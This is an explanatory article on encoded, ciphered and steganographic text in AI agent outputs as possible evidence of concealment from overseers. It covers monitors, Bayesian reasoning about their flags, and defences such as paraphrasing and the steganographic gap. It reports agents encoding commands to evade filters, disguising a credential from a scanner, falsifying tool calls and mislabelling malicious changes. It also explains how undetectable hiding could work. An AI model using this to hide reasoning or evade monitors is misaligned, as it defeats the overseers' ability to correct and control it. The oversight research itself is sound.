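# Encoded and obfuscated text in AI outputs as evidence of concealment

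## Encoded text in model outputs and why an overseer might look for it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly write in ordinary human language. Occasionally they produce base64 (a standard way of turning computer data into plain characters such as letters and digits), text in cipher, clipped shorthand, or prose that nobody can follow, sometimes without being asked to. The unrequested cases matter most with agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. The people responsible for an agent depend heavily on its written record to find out what it is doing, so if it writes a block of base64 that nobody asked for, they have reason to ask whether it is hiding something.

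The string alone cannot settle that. Software encodes text all day for dull reasons, and a model trained on code and web pages has seen a great deal of it. But an agent that was keeping a command from a reviewer might encode it too, and the two strings would look alike. What an overseer may conclude depends on why the text took that form and on who was in a position to read it. (An overseer here is anyone who answers for the agent's conduct, such as a developer's safety team or a company running the agent, or a model that they set to read on their behalf.)

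### Kinds of unreadable text

People use "encoded", "encrypted" and "obfuscated" loosely, which causes trouble because the methods differ in who can undo them. The word "Man" can illustrate most of them.

- An encoding rewrites data in other symbols by a public rule, with no key, so that anyone can reverse it. In base64 "Man" becomes "TWFu".
- A cipher rewrites text so that a reader who lacks the rule or key cannot read it. Moving each letter three places along the alphabet turns "Man" into "Pdq", though a cipher this feeble falls to anyone who tries all the shifts.
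- Compression packs the same content into fewer symbols. A compression program does this by algorithm; a model may do it by dropping words, as in "usr wants refund, >30d, decline".
- Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary, so that a reader does not suspect it is there. The first letters of "Meet after noon" spell "man".
- Illegible text is output that a human reader cannot follow, whether or not it carries a message. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), gives the phrase "disclaimer illusions", which turned up in a model's reasoning in the middle of a maths problem.

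"Illegible" describes an effect on a reader, while the other terms describe methods, so a string can be both encoded and illegible. Legibility also depends on the reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility by having a capable language model grade the reasoning using a fixed prompt, and it leaves open the possibility that an AI reader might follow text that humans cannot. Base64, for example, looks like noise to a person, but a one-line command can decode it.

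Steganography also differs from ciphers and encodings in being covert. In *NEST*, a study of whether models can hide their reasoning, Karpov (2026) uses the word only for writing that hides the fact that anything is hidden. Cipher text is overt because a reader can see that something is there, even without being able to tell what it says. An overseer can therefore count the overt cases and ask about them, which is why they make up most of the available evidence. Karpov also separates out misleading text that contains no code, such as a plausible excuse composed after the fact, which can appear in a transcript with no odd strings.

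### How base64 works

A computer stores each letter of simple English text as a byte, a number written with eight binary digits (bits). The letters of "Man" have the values 77, 97 and 110. Base64 joins the three bytes into one row of 24 bits and cuts the row again every six bits instead of every eight:

```
01001101 01100001 01101110       three bytes:  77, 97, 110
010011 010110 000101 101110      four groups:  19, 22, 5, 46
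```

Six bits can take 64 values, and the standard assigns a printable character to each: capital letters for 0 to 25, lowercase letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, then "+" and "/". Looking up 19, 22, 5 and 46 gives T, W, F and u. When the input length is not a multiple of three bytes, the encoder fills out the last group with zeros and marks the gap with an equals sign, so "Ma" becomes "TWE=". Because every three bytes become four characters, the result is a third longer than the original, so saving space cannot explain a model's use of base64 on plain text.

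Base64 exists because many channels accept only plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for these schemes, gives this as the usual reason and adds that encoding lets people handle arbitrary data in a text editor. Email programs use base64 for attachments, and web pages use it for small images. The standard also warns that base64 "visually hides otherwise easily recognized information, such as passwords", but does not protect it from anyone who decodes it. Josefsson mentions users who shared the details of a network exchange, perhaps to illustrate some other problem, and revealed their password because they did not know this. An overseer can likewise decode base64 in a model's output, but a person skimming the output or a program searching it for particular words would miss the encoded content.

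### Where encoded text can appear, and who reads it

A transcript is the full record of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results, though different readers see different parts of it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its May 2026 report, lists four things overseers can examine: the model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it computes), its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and its communication with other AI systems. Encoded text can appear in any of these except the activations, which are not text.

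The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers can read it in full, but their customers often cannot. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogued vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models a summary and a count of the hidden tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic can return the full text or a model-written summary, though for some models the default is to omit the reasoning. One safety argument for keeping the reasoning private is that developers would feel pressure to clean it up for publication, making it less honest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, declines to recommend publication for this reason in its *Issue Brief* (2026). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see the same danger but add that users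 could spot and report problems, and they make no recommendation. Few people outside the developer can see an encoded passage in a chain of thought, so a model that put one there to hide something would mostly be hiding it from the developer's own monitoring.

The final answer goes to the user, who will notice a block of gibberish and may ask about it. A tool call, an instruction an agent uses to run a command or query a service, goes first to a program, which executes it whether or not a person could read it. Some products require a person to approve each call, and logging software usually keeps a copy. Files are harder to oversee because the reader may be a user who opens the file a week later, another program, or a later run of the same agent. A reviewer who has only the transcript sees a file's contents only if the agent wrote or displayed them there.

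When agents message each other, the intended reader is another model, and people may never look at the messages unless something goes wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. But messages between agents can be unreadable for reasons the agents didn't cause. In *Regression*, a complaint on the public issue tracker of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, ignatremizov objected that a change merged in June 2026 encrypts the messages agents send one another and so removes a readable record of the tasks they hand out. A reviewer who didn't know about the change would find text that no human could read, even though the model had no part in encrypting it.

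### Monitors, and why developers read chains of thought

Nobody can read all of this by hand, so developers use monitors, programs that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. The monitor is often another language model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe it as common practice to have such a model review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. When the monitor flags something, the system may block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case up for closer review. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company's internal monitoring starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

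Models write out their reasoning mainly because it improves their performance. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a second use, which is that another model can read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The main reason is how reasoning models are trained. They learn largely by reinforcement, in which a reward for the final result strengthens whatever led to it. If the reward depends only on the result, nothing directly pushes the model to make its reasoning look respectable, and the reasoning may show intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state their plans outright, in phrases like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage".

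They also offer a structural argument that bears directly on encoded text. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so to feed the result of a late layer back into an early one, the model has to write it down as a token and read it at the next step. A long enough sequence of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. This means the model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. It may also tend to do so on easier ones, but nothing guarantees that it will.

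But the argument shows only that the information is somewhere in the text, not that a person can read it. In principle, the tokens could have meanings that only the model can decode. Korbak and colleagues think present models do not work this way, because training on human writing strongly inclines them to use words as humans do. Ciphered reasoning, meaning a chain of thought written in encrypted, translated or compressed text, would still serve as the model's working memory, but the overseer could no longer read it. That is the main reason an overseer might look for encoded text, whether or not any given string turns out to be innocent.

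Even readable reasoning is limited as evidence, because it is an incomplete account of the computation and a model can do something harmful that takes little reasoning without writing anything incriminating. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It tracked two indirect measures, how much a model can work out without writing anything and how far it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Improvements in basic training and some changes of architecture increase the first, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. Rein (2026), however, observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and logs, and still seem relatively bad at covering their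 tracks. He nonetheless advises treating transcripts as untrusted input, since an agent writes much of what its reviewers will read.

### Four reasons for an encoded string

Spontaneous encoding is encoding that the user, the task and the tool's format did not call for. Establishing that a string fits this definition takes some work. For example, an agent might have to put a short script on another machine, and its transcript might show a tool call containing a block of base64. There are at least four possible explanations for how that block came to be there.

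A model may have encoded text because the channel required it. For example, a tool might accept only a single line of plain characters, while the script being sent contains line breaks and quotation marks that would get mangled. Encoding the script in Base64 preserves these characters, and any competent engineer might do the same. A reviewer who does not know the tool's limits will mistake this for spontaneous encoding.

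Or the agent may have encoded the script out of habit. Public code contains many scripts that pass data this way, and a model trained on them may repeat the pattern even where plain text would have worked. Training can also produce habits of its own. Techno 之王 recounts observations by Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research who has read large amounts of private model reasoning. He attributes its odd vocabulary to the lack of any training pressure to keep the chain of thought in standard English. That explanation concerns strange wording rather than base64, but in both cases text can become hard to read without anyone intending it.

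A third possibility is that the model encoded the script to get it past a filter. Many systems block commands or messages that contain certain words or patterns, and a base64 version of the script no longer contains them.

Finally, the agent may have been hiding the script from a human or model overseer who would read it and object. This is concealment, which means writing something in a way that keeps an overseer from learning what it says or does.

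Filter evasion and concealment support different conclusions about an agent, though both involve encoding something to avoid a check. An agent that notes in plain English "the filter rejects this command, so I will encode it" has defeated the filter but told everyone who reads its reasoning what it did. That may be serious misconduct, because someone put the filter there for a reason, but it is not an attempt to hide the act from the overseer. An agent trying to conceal its actions would have no use for such a note, and it would have reason to avoid base64, which is conspicuous and takes seconds to decode. The distinction is less clear when the filter is itself a language model that reads for meaning, because the same string may both get past the block and mislead a model that is checking on the overseer's behalf. Even then, the surrounding reasoning, if it is legible, can show which reader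 the agent was trying to get past. This distinction is central to interpreting much of the evidence from jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its restrictions) and from agents that encoded commands during real work.

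## How far an encoded string should raise suspicion

An encoded string can make some causes more probable, but it cannot establish which one produced it. How much it raises the probability of concealment depends on how common concealment is and how much more often concealing agents write such strings than innocent ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors.

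### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that a monitor flags every transcript containing an encoded string. In odds form the rule is then:

```
odds of concealment after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

                     share of concealing transcripts that the monitor flags
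likelihood ratio  =  ------------------------------------------------------
                     share of innocent transcripts that the monitor flags
```

The odds of concealment before a flag come from the base rate, which is how common concealment is among all transcripts. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the monitor's false positive rate. If innocent agents encode text as often as concealing ones, the ratio is 1 and the flag doesn't change the odds.

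People tend to neglect the base rate, a mistake that has long caused problems in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The odds of illness before the test are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99, so the odds after a positive result are 99 to 9,999, and the patient has roughly a 1% chance of being ill.

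Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Missing 30% of the intrusions would lower the share of genuine alarms only from 67% to 58%. But raising a false alarm on one innocent record in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

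### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Out of 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 involve concealment. Encoded text appears in 20% of those 100 and in 2% of the rest. A second, stricter monitor ignores any encoding that the task explains, such as an email attachment. It flags 10% of the concealing transcripts and 0.02% of the others.

| | Any encoding | Encoding the task does not explain |
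|---|---|---|
| Concealing transcripts flagged | 20% | 10% |
| Other transcripts flagged | 2% | 0.02% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 500 |
| True flags | 20 | 10 |
| False flags | 19,998 | about 200 |
| Probability of concealment, given a flag | about 0.1% | about 5% |

The stricter monitor loses half of the true flags but removes 99% of the false ones. A flag from it raises the probability of concealment almost 500-fold, yet about 20 in every 21 flagged transcripts are still innocent. A flag is therefore a good reason to read the transcript, but not enough to conclude that the agent was concealing something. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security. When intruders are rare, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies based on a waiting time. An overseer with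 a transcript can also search it for more evidence.

The base rate matters as much as the ratio. If one transcript in 100 involved concealment, an unexplained string would raise the probability of concealment to about 83%. Investigators of a known incident may well start from odds like that. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts METR examined, all of which had used the unsanctioned message board, expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. But a ratio taken from routine traffic would not apply there, because agents on the board commonly sent files in base64 whether or not they wanted to tamper with anything.

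Real values for the ratio are hard to get. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can assemble a reference set of innocent reasoning, because picking out the innocent examples would require the detector that the set is meant to support. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models and training methods. Their argument concerns steganography. For overt encoding, the share of all transcripts that contain it can stand in for the share of innocent transcripts that do, as long as concealment is rare, because the two will be almost the same (2.0018% against 2% in the example). This substitution fails if training has made a model habitually conceal things in most of its work.

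The numerator of the ratio is harder to estimate because it requires known cases of concealment, which come from staged experiments or from agents that were caught. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar problem with a monitor for cheating. It estimated how often the monitor missed cases by running it on examples identified by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds.

### Circumstances that change the ratio

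The agent that sent a script to another machine as a block of base64 may have been using a tool that accepts only a single line of plain characters. In that case nearly every agent would encode the script, honest or not, and the ratio is close to 1. One way to find out is to see what other agents did in the same position. The tool is the likely reason if every model encodes scripts for it, but if only one does, the cause lies in that model, though it may be only a habit from training. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes software that highlights behaviour more common in one group of agents than in others, so that people can look for kinds of misbehaviour they had not thought of. Its developers used it to discover that agents on a coding benchmark could recover the reference solutions from the project's version history, which had inflated five models' scores.

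An encoding can have a technical reason and still be part of conduct that nobody authorised. The agents on the message board committed misconduct by passing files to each other through directory names. Those names cannot hold a file's raw bytes, so the agents had to encode the files somehow, which explains the base64.

The overseer can also test the plain version of the script against any filter the agent faced. If the filter would have allowed it, evasion is a less likely motive, although the agent may have guessed wrongly about the filter. If the filter would have blocked it, suspicion rises, especially if the transcript shows that the agent tried the plain version, was refused, and then retried with a disguised one. METR quotes an agent that noticed a scanner rejecting files containing a database credential and decided to disguise the credential. That sequence is strong evidence of filter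 evasion but much weaker evidence of concealment, so each needs its own likelihood ratio.

The ratio falls if the agent disclosed the encoding, but how far depends on who could see the disclosure. A user who is told that the text was encoded because the tool strips out line breaks might object, whereas a note in the chain of thought may not have been meant for anybody. METR quotes an agent wondering whether its thoughts were logged, and found that agents keen to falsify the record of their actions showed no such interest in falsifying their reasoning. An agent can also disclose the encoding and lie about its purpose, so the overseer should check the explanation before giving it much weight.

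Innocent agents rarely write that they are encoding something to keep a monitor from understanding it, so a stated reason of that kind raises the ratio a great deal. The overseer still has to work out which monitor the agent meant. In the transcript tampering that METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick an automated scorer they believed would check their work, never to trick people. Reasoning that does not mention a monitor is less informative. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

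Often the most useful check is to decode the string and compare it with the agent's account, because the result does not depend on the agent's honesty. To continue the invented example, suppose that the content contradicts the account in 60% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones (an innocent agent may describe its script carelessly). The stricter monitor's 210 flags then divide as follows:

- The content contradicts the account in 8 transcripts, 6 of which involve concealment, so the probability is 75%.
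- The content matches the account in 202 transcripts, 4 of which involve concealment, so the probability is 2%.

A mismatch between label and content does not require encoding. Some of the agents in the message-board incident broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and METR found that they had used plain English to label malicious changes as network diagnostics or a format test. In such cases the false label is the evidence of concealment, and an encoded string would only give the overseer a reason to compare the label with the content.

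### Repeated signs from one transcript

The odds form makes it easy to add evidence, because each new sign multiplies the odds. It is also easy to misuse. If one encoded string has a ratio of 10, ten strings would seem to have a ratio of ten billion, and every agent that sent a large file would look guilty.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two encoded strings is valid only if the strings are independent given whether the agent is concealing something, and they rarely are. An innocent agent that encodes one file because the tool strips line breaks will encode the next for the same reason. The ratio for the second string should compare how often concealing and innocent agents encode again after doing so once. If 95% of concealing agents and 90% of innocent ones do, that ratio is about 1.06. Two strings that would each have a ratio of 10 on their own then have a combined ratio of about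 10.6 instead of 100.

Counting every entry on the message board separately would greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence. METR identified 1,048,169 entries there as pieces of 5,855 files, about 180 per file. Even the files were not independent, since many agents had scripts for sending them. Axelsson deals with the same problem by grouping ten log records into one event before calculating anything. For an agent, the natural unit to count is the decision to encode, and a long transcript full of base64 may contain only one such decision. Two monitors built on the same model are not independent either, because they tend to misread the same string in the same way.

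Repeated encoding becomes informative when it is selective. If an agent encodes only the commands that touch a forbidden folder and sends all its others in plain text through the same tool, the tool's limits cannot explain the difference.

### Messages found in noise

When an odd string does not decode at the first attempt, an overseer who suspects a hidden message may keep trying other decoders until one produces readable text. With enough attempts, one nearly always will, even if the string never contained a message.

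Successfully decoding a short string as base64 can mean very little. Every four-letter English word is valid base64, so a decoder will turn "disk" into three bytes just as it turns "TWFu" into "Man". Of the 256 possible values of a byte, 95 stand for printable characters, so a random group of four base64 characters has a 5% chance of decoding to three printable ones. Longer strings are far less ambiguous. A random string of 32 characters has about a 1 in 20 billion chance of decoding entirely to printable characters, so a long block that decodes to clean English does contain that English.

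Simple ciphers have the same weakness with short strings. There are 17,576 possible strings of three letters. If a dictionary lists 1,000 of them as words, trying all 25 shifts of the alphabet on a random string will produce between one and two words on average. Reading the first letters of successive words, which finds "man" in "Meet after noon", also produces words by accident. If initial letters were evenly spread, 1,000 words of ordinary prose would contain nearly 60 accidental three-letter words.

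The expected number of accidental messages is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success at each. Suppose an overseer runs 200 decoders over 10,000 fragments of an innocent transcript, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding something that looks meaningful. Those two million attempts would produce about two accidental messages on average. If most innocent transcripts yield a message, finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however sinister it sounds. Using a language model as the decoder can make this problem worse, because it may produce a plausible reading of almost anything.

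To avoid mistaking noise for a message, the overseer can choose the decoder, and decide what will count as a message, before looking. Running the same search on scrambled text then shows how many messages turn up by accident. Anwar and colleagues offer a further test, which measures how much more a text helps a reader who can decode it than a similar reader who cannot. They call this difference the steganographic gap. A phrase that an overseer has found in noise should not help either reader do anything.

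The test requires the overseer to replay the text to both readers and observe the effect safely, and it would miss a message that becomes useful only later. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that a string contains no message, because Base64 text that both readers can decode gives no gap even if it contains a real instruction.

### What the absence of encoding shows

In the worked example, 979,982 transcripts contain no encoding, including 80 of the 100 cases of concealment. Encoding is absent from 80% of transcripts with concealment and 98% of those without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.82. Finding no encoding therefore lowers the probability of concealment only slightly, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12,250. A transcript without encoding is very probably innocent, mostly because concealment was already so unlikely. Axelsson finds the same for network logs, where intrusions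 are so rare that a record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, however poor the detector is.

The average also covers agents that behave differently. Suppose that 40 of the 100 concealing agents are careless and half of these use encoding, while the other 60 are careful and never do. The overall rate is still 20%. At best, the monitor catches the 20 agents that use encoding and misses 80, of which 60 are careful. An overseer should expect a careful agent's transcript to contain no encoding even when the agent is concealing something.

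A capable agent can hide something without encoding it visibly. It could use secure steganography, which inspection of the text alone cannot reveal, give a false account in plain English, or leave the incriminating part out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected.

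An unexplained encoded string is worth following up even though a better concealer would have avoided it, because an agent with something to hide may hide it badly. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but short-sightedly, dealing with a check when it blocked their next step. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, yet the steps they took to set this up were still visible in the record. An agent this short-sighted might well put a command into base64 to hide it from a reviewer, having thought only of a program that searches for keywords.

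It is harder to say how often concealing agents are this careless. METR found that reasoning about evading people was rare and weak, but warns that its scans may have missed stronger examples. Agents that hide things conspicuously are also the most likely to be found, so known incidents probably overstate how much concealing agents rely on encoding.

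## Hidden messages that look like ordinary text

To avoid notice, an agent could hide its message in ordinary-looking prose. Cryptographers worked out decades ago the conditions under which nobody can detect such a message from the text alone.

### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden reads every message between them and will act on any sign of a secret one. Encrypting their letters would keep the plan private but reveal that they had something to hide, so they need letters that the warden will take for ordinary ones.

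The prisoners also worry that the warden will forge messages, so they attach extra digits that let the recipient check who wrote each one. Simmons showed that these digits could also carry a secret. As he explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners give up some protection against forgery to do this. If they have ten bits of authentication and use four for a hidden message, six remain to guard against forgery. The visible message does not change, and under reasonable conditions detecting the hidden one can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

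An overseer reading a transcript is in the warden's position. The two prisoners may be two agents or a single model that writes its reasoning and then reads it back.

### Measuring how well a message is hidden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, first presented in 1998, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. The warden sees a text and has to decide which of two sources produced it: a prisoner writing innocently, or a prisoner hiding a message. Write P_C(t) for the probability that an innocent prisoner produces the text t, and P_S(t) for the probability that a prisoner with something to hide produces it. Cachin measures security by the divergence between them, also called relative entropy:

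```
D(P_C ‖ P_S) = sum over all texts t of  P_C(t) × log2( P_C(t) / P_S(t) )
```

The divergence, measured in bits, is zero when the two sources give every text the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Cachin calls a hiding system ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

Suppose that the only thing that varies in a prisoner's letters is the ending. Innocent letters end with "Love" half the time and "Yours" half the time, while letters with a hidden message end with "Love" 75% of the time. Then:

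```
D = 0.5 × log2(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log2(0.5 / 0.25)
  = −0.29 + 0.50
  ≈ 0.21 bits
```

One letter gives the warden little evidence. A prisoner hiding messages ends a letter with "Love" 75% of the time, and an innocent prisoner does so 50% of the time, so one "Love" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But if each prisoner sends 100 letters and chooses each ending independently, a warden who accuses anyone with at least 63 "Love" endings would wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of innocent prisoners and miss fewer than 1% of those hiding messages.

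With a divergence of zero, every text has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so reading one letter or a hundred doesn't change the odds of concealment. Cachin's analysis shows that no processing of the texts can increase the divergence, so a more capable monitor would not help if it still worked from the text alone. When the divergence is a small positive number of bits, ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a share 2^−ε of the hidden messages. For a divergence of 0.01 bits, that is more than 99% of them.

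Keeping a message secret does not by itself lower the divergence. Cachin describes a scheme that changes at most two bits of a long text and keeps the message perfectly secret, but breaks a regularity that all innocent texts share. The warden can't read the message but can always tell that it is there, so the divergence is infinite.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as an innocent message. A properly encrypted message looks like random bits, so it would be perfectly hidden if innocent messages were random bits too. Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners send random bits, but an agent's overseer may allow them. If an agent's job includes sending encrypted files in base64, one more would not stand out, even though anyone can see that it is encoded.

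### Why language models make hiding easier

To keep the divergence low, the prisoner needs to know how innocent letters are distributed, but nobody can write down the probability of every letter a person might send. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that some assumptions about the source of innocent text are unavoidable.

The distribution of a language model's text is available because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step. Software then picks one at random using those probabilities. In principle, someone who controls this choice could use it to encode a message while still picking each token with the probability the model assigned it. The text would read like the model's normal output and have the same distribution.

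Besides the probabilities, the sender and recipient need control over the random choice and a shared way to read the result. In *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), which restates Cachin's setting for modern methods, the recipient decodes with a private key. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that concealment does not strictly require a secret key if the hidden data already looks like random noise, but the two sides still need to agree on how to read the result.

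The same paper shows that the amount of hidden data can approach the amount of randomness in the source. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured that randomness for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its answers to a set of general instructions averaged 1,274 characters and contained about 783 bits of random choice. In theory, such an answer could therefore hide at most about 98 bytes, enough for a sentence of plain English.

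A model acting alone would find this much harder, because it normally doesn't control the software that picks its tokens. It could change its own token probabilities, but its text would then have a different distribution than it would without the message. Karpov tested whether current models can hide reasoning on request and concluded in February 2026 that agents do not yet need monitoring for steganography. The mathematical results are more worrying when a person or program with access to the sampling software helps the model.

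### The paraphrase test

Without a trustworthy sample of innocent reasoning, an overseer has no P_C to put in Cachin's formula. The overseer can instead change the wording and see what happens. American postal censors rephrased telegrams in the Second World War in case the exact words were a code. When one censor changed "dead" to "deceased" in a telegram about someone's father, the recipient asked whether he was dead or deceased, suggesting that the choice of word carried a hidden meaning.

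The same idea can be used to test language models. If a model relies on a code in the wording of its reasoning, paraphrasing that reasoning should destroy the code and make the answers worse. If the answers are just as good, the model probably wasn't relying on the exact wording. Roger and Greenblatt cite a 2023 result by Lanham and colleagues that models of the time were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their reasoning on maths and logic problems, and infer that this reasoning was unlikely to contain anything hidden.

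They also showed that a model can learn such a code. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to begin its answers with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for the result of an intermediate step. The task was to work out a user's politics from indirect clues and express agreement. The model did this 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Choosing the opening sentence at random gave no improvement, so the gain came from the information in the choice. Two of the six training runs failed to learn the code properly.

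Roger and Greenblatt then tried paraphrasing as a defence. They built several hiding schemes, mostly using GPT-4, and had the weaker GPT-3.5 reword the results because they expected it could not decode the hidden messages well enough to preserve them. Under the right conditions, no more than about three bits per kilobyte of text survived. Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, far too few for detailed reasoning but enough for a signal such as "go ahead". The rewording also reduced the quality of answers to general instructions by 8%, but did little harm to maths answers.

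Some choices are hard to paraphrase. A weak model may not be able to replace one large prime number with another, or tell whether two steps in a program can safely be swapped. This matters for agents because their transcripts are full of code and commands.

In a later version of the test, described in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) trained some copies of a base model on a more advanced model's original reasoning and others on a paraphrase of it. If the original contained a useful code, the copies trained on it should do better. The two groups performed about equally on a set of maths problems, which suggests that encoded reasoning played no significant role there. Anthropic has since used this method on its own models. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, models trained either way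 solved about 86% of maths problems at the first attempt.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues criticise this test and prefer the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who can decode it than a similar reader who cannot. Someone who hides a message normally wants its reader to use it, so the gap may be measurable even when the text is perfectly disguised.

They call the reader who knows the code the receiver, and the comparison reader, a trusted model of similar ability, the sentinel. The overseer chooses a task X with a known correct answer Y and gives it to both, first without the suspicious text Z and then with it. U stands for the best average score that a reader can achieve:

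```
receiver's gain:     I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X)
sentinel's gain:     I_sen = U_sen(Y | X, Z) − U_sen(Y | X)
steganographic gap:  Δ = I_rec − I_sen
normalised gap:      Δ / I_rec
```

A normalised gap of 0 means the text helps both readers equally, and a gap of 1 means it helps only the receiver. When a model is suspected of hiding its own reasoning, that model serves as the receiver.

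Cachin's measure is closely related to a special case of this one. Suppose the task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message, texts with and without one are equally common, and the receiver always knows the answer. The normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. Perfect hiding gives a gap of 1. In the prisoner's letters example, the distance is 0.25, so the gap is 0.75.

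### What the experiments measured

Because present models hide things poorly, Anwar and colleagues mostly simulated the hiding with ciphers and codewords. A human would notice nearly all of these, so the experiments test whether the gap tracks differences in what two readers can use, but not whether it can detect a model skilfully hiding things with a method it devised itself.

The first experiment varied the strength of the encoding. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote reasoning for school maths problems. The same model saw the original reasoning when acting as receiver and, when acting as sentinel, a version in which each word had a certain chance of being in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The receiver and the sentinel each solved about 32% of the problems without the reasoning, and the receiver solved about 91%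 with it.

| Chance that a word was in cipher | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap, percentage points | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | −1 | about 0 |
| 50% | 67% | 24 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 39% | 52 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 28% | 59 | 1.00 |

The sentinel did worse when everything was in cipher than when it had no reasoning to read. The researchers counted its gain as zero in such cases, because a sensible reader can ignore useless text.

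The size of the gap depended heavily on the task. Rot13 does not change digits, so for the results above the researchers first had a model spell out the numbers in words. When they left the digits in place and enciphered every word, the gap on maths answers was less than one percentage point, because the sentinel could follow the numbers. They had also planted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" in half of the texts. The gap for detecting these was 45 points, so an overseer checking only the maths would have missed what the cipher was hiding.

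A second experiment used codewords in a puzzle about tracking coin flips. The puzzle comes from *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf and colleagues, 2025), which studies hiding that models learn under training pressure. Anwar and colleagues trained one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to also use "East" and "West" as alternatives. A sentinel that had learned no codewords had a normalised gap of 0.92 on the larger code and 0.70 on the smaller one. A sentinel that knew the smaller code had a gap of only 0.29 on the larger one, so knowing half of a code seems to help a reader guess the rest.

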